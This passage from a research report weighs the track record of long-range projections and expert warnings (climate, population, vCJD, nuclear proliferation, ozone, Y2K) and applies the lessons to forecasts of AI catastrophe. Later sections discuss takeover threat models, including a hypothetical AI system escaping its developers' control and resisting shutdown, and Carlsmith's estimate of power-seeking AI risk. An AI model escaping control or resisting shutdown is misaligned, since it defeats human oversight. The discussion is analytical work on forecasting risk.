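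Hausfather and colleagues made this correction for all 17 projections, and 14 were then consistent with observations. The best-known projection it improved is the one James Hansen of NASA presented to Congress in 1988. The scenario he called the most plausible overestimated later warming by about 54%. But it also overestimated the growth in forcing by 27%, mainly because it assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a family of gases that includes the old refrigerants. After correcting for the excess forcing, the scenario still overestimated warming per watt by roughly a fifth, which is within the margin of error.

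The researchers also gave each projection a skill score, on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the correction. The correction did not improve every model's results, because several models from the 1970s had been right partly by luck. They ignored the heat that the oceans absorb, which made their projected warming too fast, and they ignored every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made it too slow.

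The physics can be projected far ahead because it doesn't change over time. Carbon dioxide absorbs heat the same way now as it did in John Tyndall's laboratory in 1859, and warmer air can hold more water vapour in any century. We have no comparable law for predicting how much coal people will burn. That depends on population, prices, inventions and legislation, some of which is a response to the projections themselves. Most of the old projections overestimated carbon dioxide concentrations, in some cases by 40 parts per million.

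This is why climate scientists distinguish a conditional projection from a forecast. A conditional projection says how much the world will warm if emissions follow a certain path. A forecast says how much it will warm, so it also needs a probability for each path:

P(warming) = P(warming | path 1) × P(path 1) + P(warming | path 2) × P(path 2) + …

Climate models estimate how much warming would follow from a given emissions path, not how likely that path is. Someone who treats the warming projected for a high-emissions path as a prediction is implicitly assuming that the path is certain.

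A weakness of conditional projections is that their makers can blame any miss on the condition. This test was fair because the modellers had published their assumptions in advance and other scientists measured the actual forcing. A model could still fail the test, and one from 1971 projected too little warming with or without a correction for the actual forcing.

Sea level is harder to project, because it depends on ice as well as heat. In 1996 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific body on the subject, projected a rise of almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years. In 2025 Torbjörn Törnqvist, Sönke Dangendorf and colleagues compared this with satellite measurements, which showed a rise of 9 centimetres. Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* also reports that the panel underestimated the contribution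 of melting ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres. Since the projected total was only about 1 centimetre too low, the panel must have overestimated other contributions.

The ice sheets are the main concern. In 1996 scientists knew little about how warm seawater could destabilise Antarctic ice from below, and modellers cannot include a process they don't know about. Current projections include a small, very uncertain chance that an ice sheet will collapse this century. Decades of accurate projections of gradual melting give little reason to trust any estimate of that chance.

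### Population and resources

The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, and that it was too late for any emergency programme to prevent this. There were famines in that decade, but none on that scale. The economist Julian Simon and the statistician Hans Rosling said that Ehrlich had assumed endless exponential population growth and no technological or social progress. Masrani repeats their diagnosis in *Why longtermism isn't an idea that could save one hundred billion trillion lives*, an essay against long-range prediction. In fact, farmers in Asia planted new high-yielding wheat and rice, and families had fewer children.

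Population growth was much easier to predict than its consequences. Open Philanthropy quotes a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. The actual figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was about 4% too high. Demographers benefit from the fact that most people who will be alive in 20 years have already been born. Ehrlich went wrong in predicting how many people would starve as the population grew, which depended on what farmers and governments would do.

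*The Limits to Growth* (1972) was more careful. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built a computer model in which population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another, and ran it under different assumptions. The team concluded that if growth continued unchanged, its limits would become evident by 2072 and a "sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industry would follow. It also concluded that people could change course and avoid this.

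Masrani treats the book as another failed prediction, in which the researchers mistook a trend for a law. That seems premature, because the date given is 2072, and a little unfair, because the researchers said explicitly that the trend could change. Their main result was a projection of what would happen if little was done.

In 2008, Graham Turner, of Australia's national science agency, compared the model's scenarios with three decades of data and found that the data had roughly followed the standard run, which ends in collapse. Gaya Herrington repeated the exercise in 2021 and found that two scenarios fitted best, one ending in collapse and the other in a gentler decline. Supporters say such results vindicate the model. Critics answer that the curves in most of the scenarios rise together for the first few decades and separate only when the limits begin to constrain growth.

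The critics are right that nobody has yet been able to test the projected collapse, which is the part people argue about. A good fit up to now is useful evidence that the model describes growth reasonably well.

### Deaths from variant CJD

In March 1996 British scientists reported a new, fatal brain disease in ten patients. They suspected the cause was beef from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease". Much of the population had eaten such beef, and the disease, variant CJD, took years to cause symptoms.

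Around 2000 the epidemiologist Roy Anderson, then at Oxford, estimated that between 63 and 136,000 people in the United Kingdom would die of variant CJD, the human form of mad cow disease. He later told Prospect that his group had not known how infectious the beef was or how long the disease took to appear, and that "in a normal world we wouldn't have published". Some people found even his upper figure reassuring, because others had feared millions of deaths.

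The range was so wide because the early deaths were consistent with epidemics of very different sizes. Ten early deaths might be ten of an eventual 100 if the disease usually took about ten years to appear, or ten of 100,000 if it usually took several decades. More data on those deaths could not show which was right, so the researchers had to wait and see whether the number of deaths per year kept rising.

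A rival group at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine expected about 100 vCJD deaths a year and no more than a few thousand in all, according to Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll*. Anderson's side called this too optimistic, but deaths had already peaked, at 28 in 2000. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (2003), by Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues including Anderson, lowered the upper limit for future deaths to 540, from about 7,000 the year before, and gave a best estimate of 40.

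The projections then became more pessimistic again. Surveys of removed appendixes suggested that about one Briton in several thousand carried the abnormal protein without being ill. Nearly all the patients had the same variant of one gene, which about 40% of the population shares, and the other 60% might be taking longer to fall ill. Garske and Ghani (2010), in *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, allowed for this possibility and for infection through blood transfusions. They projected a long tail of cases, with a peak of about 11 a year.

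*Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK* (Roberts, Riley and colleagues, 2025) gives the 2010 projection as a median of 390 future cases. The deaths in the table below come from the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025).

| Projection | Deaths or cases projected | Deaths so far |
|---|---|---|
| Anderson, around 2000 | 63 to 136,000 in all | 178 |
| London School, soon afterwards | A few thousand at most | 178 |
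| Ghani and colleagues, 2003 | 40 after 2002 (range 9 to 540) | 57 |
| Garske and Ghani, 2010 | 390 to come (range 84 to 3,000) | 7 since 2010 |

Anderson's range contained the right answer, but its upper end was over 2,000 times its lower end, so it gave the public almost no guidance. The 2003 projection was good, but it came after the peak, when researchers could tell from the epidemic roughly how long the disease took to appear. Even the lower end of the 2010 range will almost certainly prove too high. Nobody in Britain has died of the disease since 2016, and Roberts and colleagues put the chance of no further cases at 48% and the expected number at 2.7.

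When they fitted their model only to data up to 2006, it projected about 7 later cases in the main genetic group, but 18 occurred. Still, an error of 11 cases matters much less than one of 100,000.

Human responses explain little of the gap between these projections and the outcome, whereas Ehrlich's critics could point to new crops and smaller families. Most of the people at risk had eaten the contaminated beef before anyone made the projections, so later policy could not prevent their exposure. The epidemiologists had sound enough equations but lacked a measurement that nobody could make at the time.

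### Borders and bombs

Tetlock's 2005 study of expert political forecasts mostly covered one to five years, though Kahneman and Klein took his work to show that long-range political forecasting was impossible. The experts did better than chance but struggled to beat educated people from other fields or a simple extrapolation of past rates. Tetlock has since complained that eager reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. In his later book on superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts), he still held that there was no evidence that anyone could predict politics ten years ahead "beyond the excruciatingly obvious".

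Tetlock had also asked some of his forecasters a few longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, and by 2022 the outcomes were known. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. The forecasters gave the probability that each of about 20 countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged the likelihood of 40 possible border changes and secessions. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of predicting them correctly.

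The study scores each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 90% forecast scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

| Average error score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
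| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: base rate | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: base rate | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The base-rate rows show the score from assigning every country the average frequency of change, which is a demanding comparison because nobody knew that frequency in advance. All groups became less accurate over longer horizons, and their error grew about two and a half times as fast on borders as on nuclear weapons. Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate than everyone else over 10 and 25 years, but specialists in border disputes had no advantage at any horizon.

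The proliferation specialists raised the alarm selectively. Over 25 years, they gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that went on to declare nuclear weapons and 9% to those that didn't. When they put a probability above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the other forecasters. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring nuclear weapons and that North Korea was "5 to 10 years away". India and Pakistan tested weapons the next year, and North Korea did so in 2006.

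The specialists still did better when the researchers counted only the three countries that did declare weapons, so their advantage did not come only from ruling out countries such as Sweden and Brazil, which any attentive reader could have done. But three countries is a very small sample, and only 15 forecasters counted as proliferation specialists, some of whom spent about a minute on each country. The result casts doubt on Kahneman and Klein's claim that the task is impossible, but it does not show how often specialists can do it.

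The most likely reason for the difference between the subjects is that building a bomb takes years and leaves traces. A country needs enriched uranium or plutonium, a programme that others can often detect, and a reason to want the weapon. The engineering is well understood, but nobody can explain equally well why borders change.

The forecasters of 1997 also estimated the chance of nuclear war within 25 years. Proliferation specialists put it at 11% on average, and the others at 18%. No war occurred, so the specialists scored better. This kind of scoring always favours the lowest estimate when the event hasn't happened. If a war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the others. The researchers admit that nobody knows whether the true risk was 5% a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world had about a 28% chance of getting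 through 25 years without a nuclear war.

### Which parts of a projection hold

These records don't suggest that projection-based fields are unreliable as a class. The length of a projection is also a poor guide to its accuracy. Several climate models from the 1970s accurately projected the following 30 years, whereas Ehrlich was wrong about the decade after his forecast.

It is more useful to examine what each step of a projection depends on. Steps that relied on well-tested physics held up over decades, as did those that relied on quantities that change course slowly, such as world population. Projections of how countries would acquire nuclear weapons, a slow and visible process, held up to some extent. The errors came from steps that depended on how people would react, what they would invent, a biological quantity nobody had measured, or a threshold nobody had seen crossed. One such step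 can make a projection wildly wrong even if the others are excellent. For example, Ehrlich could have forecast population perfectly and still been wrong about the famines.

The errors also ran in both directions. The famine predictions and the later CJD projections were far too high, but the IPCC underestimated the melting of ice sheets, and Tetlock's forecasters on average gave too low a probability to border changes. Distrust of a projection is therefore a good reason to widen the range around it in both directions, but not a general reason to assume a better outcome than the expert fears.

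### Whether AI has anything like climate physics

Masrani distinguishes climate prediction, which rests on laws that hold everywhere and always, from predictions about advanced AI, which rest on trends that can stop. For example, a child who grows one foot in the first year and two in the second will not be 50 feet tall at 50. Masrani also cites the philosopher Karl Popper's argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it is strongly influenced by the growth of knowledge, and nobody can predict what we will know in the future.

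Popper's argument that history is unpredictable doesn't justify dismissing long-range warnings about technology. People can often predict that an invention will come, even though nobody can describe it in detail before someone makes it. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for roughly half a century, and engineers planned around this without knowing how the later chips would be made. Popper also wrote that his argument allows predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions. One such prediction is that if developers train AI systems in a certain way, the systems will try to gain control. That prediction may be false, but Popper's argument doesn't refute it.

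Max Daniel, a researcher Masrani is answering, argues that predicting dangerous AI is harder than predicting the climate of 2100 but is the same kind of problem, since both use laws and trends. The strongest evidence for his view is that some AI trends have been regular for years. For example, language models' error in predicting text has fallen along a fairly smooth curve as developers added data and computing power. Masrani called it "completely nonsensical" to predict that AI with general human abilities would arrive within 50 years. His dismissal looks much too confident now that AI systems complete around 40% of the freelance jobs in the test Christiano cited.

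A climate projection needs both a path for emissions and a physical model that turns emissions into warming. AI trends correspond to the emissions path. They describe how capable the systems may become if investment and research continue, and they depend on human choices, as emissions do. But AI has no tested model that turns a given level of capability into a probability of catastrophe. Researchers have made arguments about that step and run experiments on present systems, but no one has observed such a catastrophe at even a small scale and fitted a curve to it, as climate scientists have done with the first degree of warming.

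Regular trends can't fill this gap, for the same reason that three decades of growth could not confirm the collapse projected in *The Limits to Growth*. People who expect AI to take control and people who expect it to remain a useful tool both expect it to become more capable in the meantime. Each new result on a capability test is about equally likely on either view, so it should affect a reader's estimate of when powerful AI will arrive far more than their estimate of whether it will be fatal.

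The lack of a tested model is a reason to doubt confident reassurances as well as warnings. Ehrlich left out the new crops, and a projection of AI catastrophe could go wrong by leaving out safety methods that researchers have yet to invent. The IPCC left out a way for ice sheets to melt because nobody knew enough about it, and an equally careful projection that AI will be safe could leave out a way for training to go wrong.

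## How often past warnings about technology proved right

When a warning depends on a step that nobody can test, outsiders can still ask how often experts' earlier warnings about technology were right. Two research projects have tried to count. In one, a little over half of the warnings were valid. In the other, researchers examined 88 warnings that critics had dismissed as false alarms and agreed with the critics about only four. The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers chose cases and defined "false alarm" differently.

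### Mazur's 31 warnings

In the 1970s a team led by Edward Lawless collected more than 200 episodes since the Second World War in which news about a technology had alarmed part of the public. The team studied 45 of them in detail for a 1977 book. The researchers meant these to be representative but had no strict rule for choosing them, and they left out ordinary accidents and workplace dangers.

A generation later, the sociologist Allan Mazur reviewed 31 of these controversies, dating from 1948 to 1971, in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004) to see which alarms had been justified. He used old cases because decades of research had since settled many of them. Examples in Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks* include thalidomide, asbestos, X-rays and the artificial sweeteners called cyclamates. Mazur judged that 18 of the warnings pointed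 to real health threats and 13 did not.

He also examined whether the true warnings had looked different from the start, and found that they usually had. The journalist J. W. Anderson describes the differences in Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of the book. Warnings that came out of normal research at a recognised scientific institution proved true more than twice as often as those from government officials or citizen campaigners, so fewer than half of the latter can have been true. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared on their own than if the news was already full of other health scares.

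In Mazur's cases, warnings that scientists or journalists had worked hard to publicise were as likely to be valid as those that received routine coverage. These cases therefore give no reason to treat heavy promotion as a sign that a warning about AI is false, even if critics are right that AI companies hype the danger of their products.

Mazur's two signs can mislead. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about the pesticide DDT, had some scientific training but wrote as a journalist and citizen. Her readers also remembered two recent scares, a false one about weedkiller on cranberries and a true one about thalidomide. Her warning looked weak on both signs, yet DDT did serious harm to wildlife. The AI warnings of September 2026 look weak on the same signs, since they reached the public through a resignation post on X amid much other alarming news about AI. That is a reason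 for some caution, but the signs reflect tendencies in a sample of 31.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency, which advises the European Union, published a collection of ignored warnings in 2001. Its editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but received none they considered suitable. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner later searched the literature and interviewed experts on the agency's behalf, and found 88 alleged false alarms. Many came from a few sceptical works, such as *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* by the American Council on Science and Health.

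Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 cases. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (defined as 67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unresolved | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
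| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Trade-off between two risks | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

The other three false alarms were about the sweetener saccharin, irradiated food and a disease of maize called Southern corn leaf blight. Saccharin caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism was not relevant to humans.

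Swine flu is the most instructive of the four cases because the experts almost all agreed. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions of people in 1918 and 1919. One soldier died. Scientists had one theory that major epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in the United States in 1946, 1957 and 1968, and another that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. The experts whom President Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country.

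About 40 million of 200 million Americans had the vaccine before the government stopped the programme because of reports that it occasionally caused a paralysing nerve disease. The epidemic never came. This report classes the warning as projection-based because it predicted a fourth epidemic from the pattern of three earlier ones. A small British experiment had already suggested that the virus was mild, and one member of the government's vaccine committee had proposed storing the vaccine until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Hansen and Tickner still don't think the decision to vaccinate was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew and how many people might have died.

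### Why the two counts differ

Hansen and Tickner asked how often regulators act against dangers that do not exist. Excluding the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism makes sense for that question, because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But the claim was still a false alarm in the ordinary sense, since large studies found no link. The public may remember it as one and trust the next warning less.

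The researchers also required different amounts of evidence. Mazur counted the cranberry scare as false, but Hansen and Tickner classed it as unresolved. Hansen and Tickner's standard makes false alarms hard to find because proving that something is harmless usually takes longer than showing that it does harm.

If all 11 unregulated alarms were false and the 32 unresolved ones also prove false, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 47, or from 5% of the list to 53%. The true figure is probably well inside that range, since some of the unresolved hazards will prove real. Mazur's share of false warnings, 42%, is also inside it. Neither 5% nor 53% applies to warnings in general, because the list includes only cases that somebody had called false alarms.

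The verdicts that risks were real are also disputed. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner had published the analysis earlier, in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). Cox replied in *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) that they had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. According to Cox, they treated deliberately cautious official assumptions as true values and statistical associations as known causes, so their criteria could classify even a non-existent risk as real.

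Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stand by the main result. They suggest regulatory false alarms are rare partly because courts and cost-benefit rules make it hard for agencies to act on weak evidence. They also think some industries call real hazards false alarms as a strategy. Both explanations are plausible, but neither answers Cox's objection.

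### Mobile phones as an unresolved case

Mobile phones were an unresolved case when Hansen and Tickner wrote. Most reviews had found no harm in less than ten years of use, but there was little evidence about longer use. Researchers have since had more time to study the question.

*Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) summarises 13 reviews that the World Health Organization commissioned. One review, on cancer in humans, covered 63 studies and found that phone users had no increased risk of brain cancer. The reviewers had moderate confidence in this result, the highest grade their system allows for observational studies. In New Zealand, the rate of glioma, a type of brain cancer, fell slightly between 1995 and 2020, while phone use became almost universal. Those figures make it unlikely that phones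 raise the risk by 15% among all users, or make it two and a half times as high among the most exposed tenth of the population. *Trends in Malignant and Benign Brain Tumor Incidence and Mobile Phone Use* reports mostly stable brain tumour rates in the United States.

Elwood and Karipidis worked on the human cancer review, and critics see a conflict of interest because Karipidis also belongs to the commission that recommends exposure limits. The critics' best evidence comes from animal studies. A large American government study reported tumours in male rats, and another WHO review, led by the toxicologist Meike Mevissen, rated the evidence for brain and heart tumours in male rats as highly certain. Other scientists objected that her team had emphasised isolated positive results. Mevissen says her team had to defend itself against interference in the WHO's assessment, according to Microwave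 News, a newsletter that has covered the dispute for decades.

In January 2026 a Japanese team published *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*, a partial repeat of the American experiment. The team exposed male rats to phone radiation for more than 18 hours a day over two years and found no significant increase in tumours. Its Korean partners reported the same result a few days later.

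Kundi and Hutter (2026) also object, in *Interpretation of Epidemiological Studies on the Relationship Between Mobile Phone Use and Cancer*, that brain tumours take about 30 years to develop, so nearly all the patients in past studies must already have had a tumour when they bought a phone. They propose that phones make existing tumours grow faster. This is reasonable, but a sizeable effect should make tumours appear at younger ages, and the rates have barely changed.

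The official position on phone radiation remains unsettled. The WHO's cancer agency classed it as "possibly carcinogenic" in 2011. In 2019 and again in 2024, the agency's advisers recommended a new evaluation, but by late 2025 it had not set a date, according to *U.S. policy on wireless technologies and public health protection*. In January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration took down web pages with its earlier conclusions while the health department began a study, according to Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr. ‘Very Concerned’ About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study* (2026). The department opened an inquiry in September, and IFLScience, in *As RFK Jr. Opens Inquiry On Disputed Health Effects Of Cellphone Radiation* (2026), doubted that it would add much to what scientists had already found.

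The fear of a large increase in brain cancer now looks mistaken, although a small effect remains possible. If other unresolved cases are like this one, leaving them out of the count makes past warnings look more accurate than they were.

### What 18 in 31 can support

Mazur's result is the better starting point for a base rate, because he did not begin with warnings that sceptics had already picked out. He counted 18 of 31 warnings as valid, or 58%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 41% to 74%. Counting three fewer warnings as valid would lower the figure to 48%, and counting three more would raise it to 68%.

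The interval reflects only the uncertainty due to chance, as if the 31 cases were a random sample of warnings. But Lawless's team chose controversies that had reached the news. The bookseller Booktopia quotes a reviewer for the library magazine Choice as saying that nobody has made a comparable study of warnings that went unheeded and unpublicised but later proved true.

Mazur's count measures how often publicised warnings were right. Anyone who wants to use the figure in Bayes' rule also needs to account for the cases it leaves out: real dangers that experts said nothing about, and harmless technologies that nobody raised an alarm about.

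In this count, a "valid" warning had to point to some real threat to health, but it could be wrong about the size of the threat. By the same standard, a warning that AI will cause human extinction might count as valid because AI had caused some lesser harm. The 58% figure is therefore not the chance that an extinction warning is correct.

The chemicals and drugs in Mazur's cases already existed when the warnings appeared, so researchers could give them to animals, compare people who had used them with people who had not, and repeat the work for decades on a substance that stayed the same. Warnings of an AI takeover mostly concern systems that developers have yet to build, so there is less reason to expect experts to be right about them.

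In Mazur's sample, 18 warnings proved right and 13 proved wrong, so neither dismissing every warning nor believing every one is sensible. The sample offers only fairly modest guidance about other warnings, but it suggests that a publicised warning from scientists is a good enough reason to examine the danger.

### Ozone, the Year 2000 bug and prevented harm

Counts like these need a rule for warnings that people acted on. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, a family of gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the ground from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. Molina and Rowland were extrapolating from laboratory chemistry that nobody had tested in the stratosphere, and nobody had yet measured any such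 loss of ozone.

The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Earlier models had projected a much slower loss because they omitted reactions on icy clouds. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, and they later tightened it into a near-total ban.

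The worldwide damage predicted from ozone loss never came, and some critics called the scare exaggerated. It is one of the 88 alleged false alarms, but Hansen and Tickner class it as a real risk. The evidence supports them. Serious ozone loss appeared before the Montreal Protocol took effect, and in 1987 research aircraft over Antarctica found high levels of reactive chlorine where ozone was low. Chlorine in the stratosphere stopped rising in the 1990s, after countries cut their emissions, and the ozone layer has begun to recover. In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been lost by 2065. Nobody can check that figure, but scientists had already tested the chemistry behind it in the real atmosphere.

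The Year 2000 computer problem is harder to judge. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many computers would have read 2000 as 1900. In the 1990s some experts predicted failures of banks, power grids and air traffic control. By common estimates, companies and governments spent several hundred billion dollars finding and repairing the faults. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

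The Y2K defect was real. Some payment machines had rejected bank cards that expired in 2000, and engineers saw programs fail when they set computers' clocks forward. At a hospital laboratory in Sheffield, an unrepaired fault made a program miscalculate the ages of pregnant women, and over 150 of them received wrong estimates of the risk that their babies had Down's syndrome. But countries that had spent little or started late, such as Italy and Russia, also had few serious failures. They depended less on computers and benefited from repairs that software makers had already made for other customers, which explains some of the lack of failures but probably not all of it. The most extreme forecasts were wrong, and some of the money spent on repairs was wasted.

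When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people may have prevented it, or the warning may have been a false alarm. Evidence that distinguishes the two is more useful than the absence of a disaster. If people prevented the harm, some of it will often have appeared before they acted, and more of it should have appeared where they did little.

| Evidence | Ozone | Year 2000 bug | Swine flu in 1976 |
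|---|---|---|---|
| Harm before prevention took effect | Deep seasonal loss over Antarctica | Scattered failures with later dates | One outbreak at an army base |
| Outcome where people did little | No comparison, since all countries share the atmosphere | Few serious failures | No epidemic, though about four in five Americans had no vaccine |
| Most likely explanation | Prevented harm | Real defect, exaggerated forecasts | False alarm |

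If governments restrict AI and no catastrophe follows, it will be as hard to tell whether the warnings were right as it was for ozone, because an AI takeover would affect every country and leave none for comparison. Observers would have to rely on early, partial harms and on tests of whether the feared mechanism works.

### Apocalypses that did not happen

A broader argument against AI warnings is that people have predicted the end of civilisation many times and have always been wrong. *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, an April 2026 essay in Palladium, lists nuclear war, pollution and resource depletion, overpopulation and global warming as earlier predictions, and AI as the latest. Civilisation has survived, so people seem to predict technological apocalypses more often than they happen.

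The essay also examines when such fears arise. The writer finds no popular fear of technological doom during the Industrial Revolution or in the late nineteenth century, when trains and electric light changed daily life. British intellectuals worried that coal would run out, but the public took little notice. The fear became widespread only after the First World War, when writers everywhere began to predict that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilisation. Many of them named no particular weapon. The writer suspects that a recurring social pattern lies behind these fears, whatever the merits of each one.

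If that is right, the popularity of a fear is weak evidence that the fear is justified, because people would be afraid of something anyway. Mazur's finding that true warnings tended to appear outside a climate of alarm also suggests this. But the timing has a simpler explanation. People before 1914 may not have feared that technology would destroy civilisation because they knew of no technology that could.

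The warnings on the list have a better record than it seems. No country has fought a full-scale nuclear war, so we don't know whether one would kill everyone. Climate scientists mostly projected warming that then occurred, and did not predict a planet too hot for human life. Ehrlich's famine forecast was clearly wrong. Writers in the 1920s and 1930s correctly predicted that the next war would be more destructive, though it did not end civilisation as they had warned. The essay credits those who foresaw the bombing of cities, but notes that they overestimated its strategic effects.

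Four failures would also prove little even if all four were clear. If each prediction had a 10% chance of coming true, all four would fail about 66% of the time. At 50%, they would all fail one time in 16. The list is a good reason to doubt anyone who treats disaster as certain, but it can't distinguish a 10% risk from a 1% risk.

The writer grants that each prediction has its own reasoning, which readers should judge separately. This limits what the historical pattern can show about AI.

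### What survivors can count

The record of failed doomsday predictions also has the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found in the argument for collider safety. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be alive to record it, so anyone who looks back at such predictions will find that none has come true, however dangerous the past was.

People who survive to review past extinction warnings will find that all of them were false alarms, whether the danger was large or small. If 1,000 inhabited planets each faced four such warnings, and each warning had a 20% chance of coming true, about 410 of the planets would still have inhabitants. If the chance were 1%, about 961 would. In both cases, historians on every inhabited planet would report four false alarms.

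Philosophers disagree about whether the historians can learn anything from their own survival. John Leslie compared such cases to a prisoner who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they have all missed. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, but he would be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. On this view, survival is evidence that the danger was low. In the example, the evidence is fairly weak because survival is only about 2.3 times as likely at the lower risk as at the higher one (961 ÷ 410). The historians would still have to judge the next warning mainly on the reasons given for it.

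People can also read too much into the survivorship reply. It removes a reason to dismiss extinction warnings but gives no reason to believe them. Someone who had predicted the end of the world every year since 1900 could make the same argument. The reply also doesn't apply to warnings of disasters that would leave many survivors, such as the famines Ehrlich predicted, which billions of people would have lived to record.

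Smaller disasters can show whether the early steps of a feared catastrophe really happen, because people survive to study them. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The accident showed that a dangerous germ could escape from a guarded laboratory, which is the first step in warnings about a man-made pandemic. But anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the accident provided no evidence about whether an escaped germ would go on to infect the world.

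The same limit would apply to small accidents with AI. If a system got out of its developers' control and they shut it down a day later, the incident would show that developers can lose control, but not whether a more capable system could keep control once people tried to stop it.

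## How estimates of AI catastrophe are produced

There is no AI catastrophe on record, and researchers cannot calculate a failure rate for catastrophe from small AI accidents. Every published probability is therefore a judgment, which researchers have collected from individuals, forecasting tournaments, panels of specialists and, more recently, AI models. The estimates for catastrophe or extinction range from one in a million to more than one in five, partly because the questions are about different events.

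### Personal estimates

Hubinger's figure of over 10% and Christiano's 15% are each one person's overall judgement, based on everything he knows. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a similar estimate from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who has given a 25% chance of human extinction within a few decades. Outsiders don't learn how each person reached his number.

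Some forecasters publish the steps behind their estimates. Hadshar, who wrote about such forecasts with the institute, lists the steps the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used to estimate the risk by 2070 from AI systems that make plans and seek power. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that people would be able to build such systems at a reasonable cost, and an 80% chance that they would then have strong incentives to do so. He thought it 40% likely that safe versions would be much harder to build than dangerous ones that looked attractive, and 65% likely that some systems would then do enormous harm, such as over a trillion dollars in damage. Multiplying these gives about a 14% chance of harm on that scale. He put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%.

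The calculation looks like an engineer's event tree, but nobody has measured how often any branch occurs. Adding ten percentage points to each of the four numbers raises the result to 25%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 6%. People can also easily underestimate how much the steps depend on one another. The blogger titotal recalls in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that in 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming an even chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump survived them all, and a candidate strong enough to get through one stage was probably more likely to get through the next.

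Personal estimates are at the projection-based end of the scale, whether or not they are split into steps. Splitting an estimate does let critics see which step they reject.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. They made forecasts, debated them in teams and revised them, and the organisers gave prizes for good written arguments.

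In 2022, the organisers had no way to check forecasts about 2100, so for questions about years after 2030 they used reciprocal scoring. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored higher the closer they came. The theory is that effort brings everyone nearer the truth, so the best way to predict other people's careful answers is to find the right one. But the method can also reward participants for agreeing on a wrong answer.

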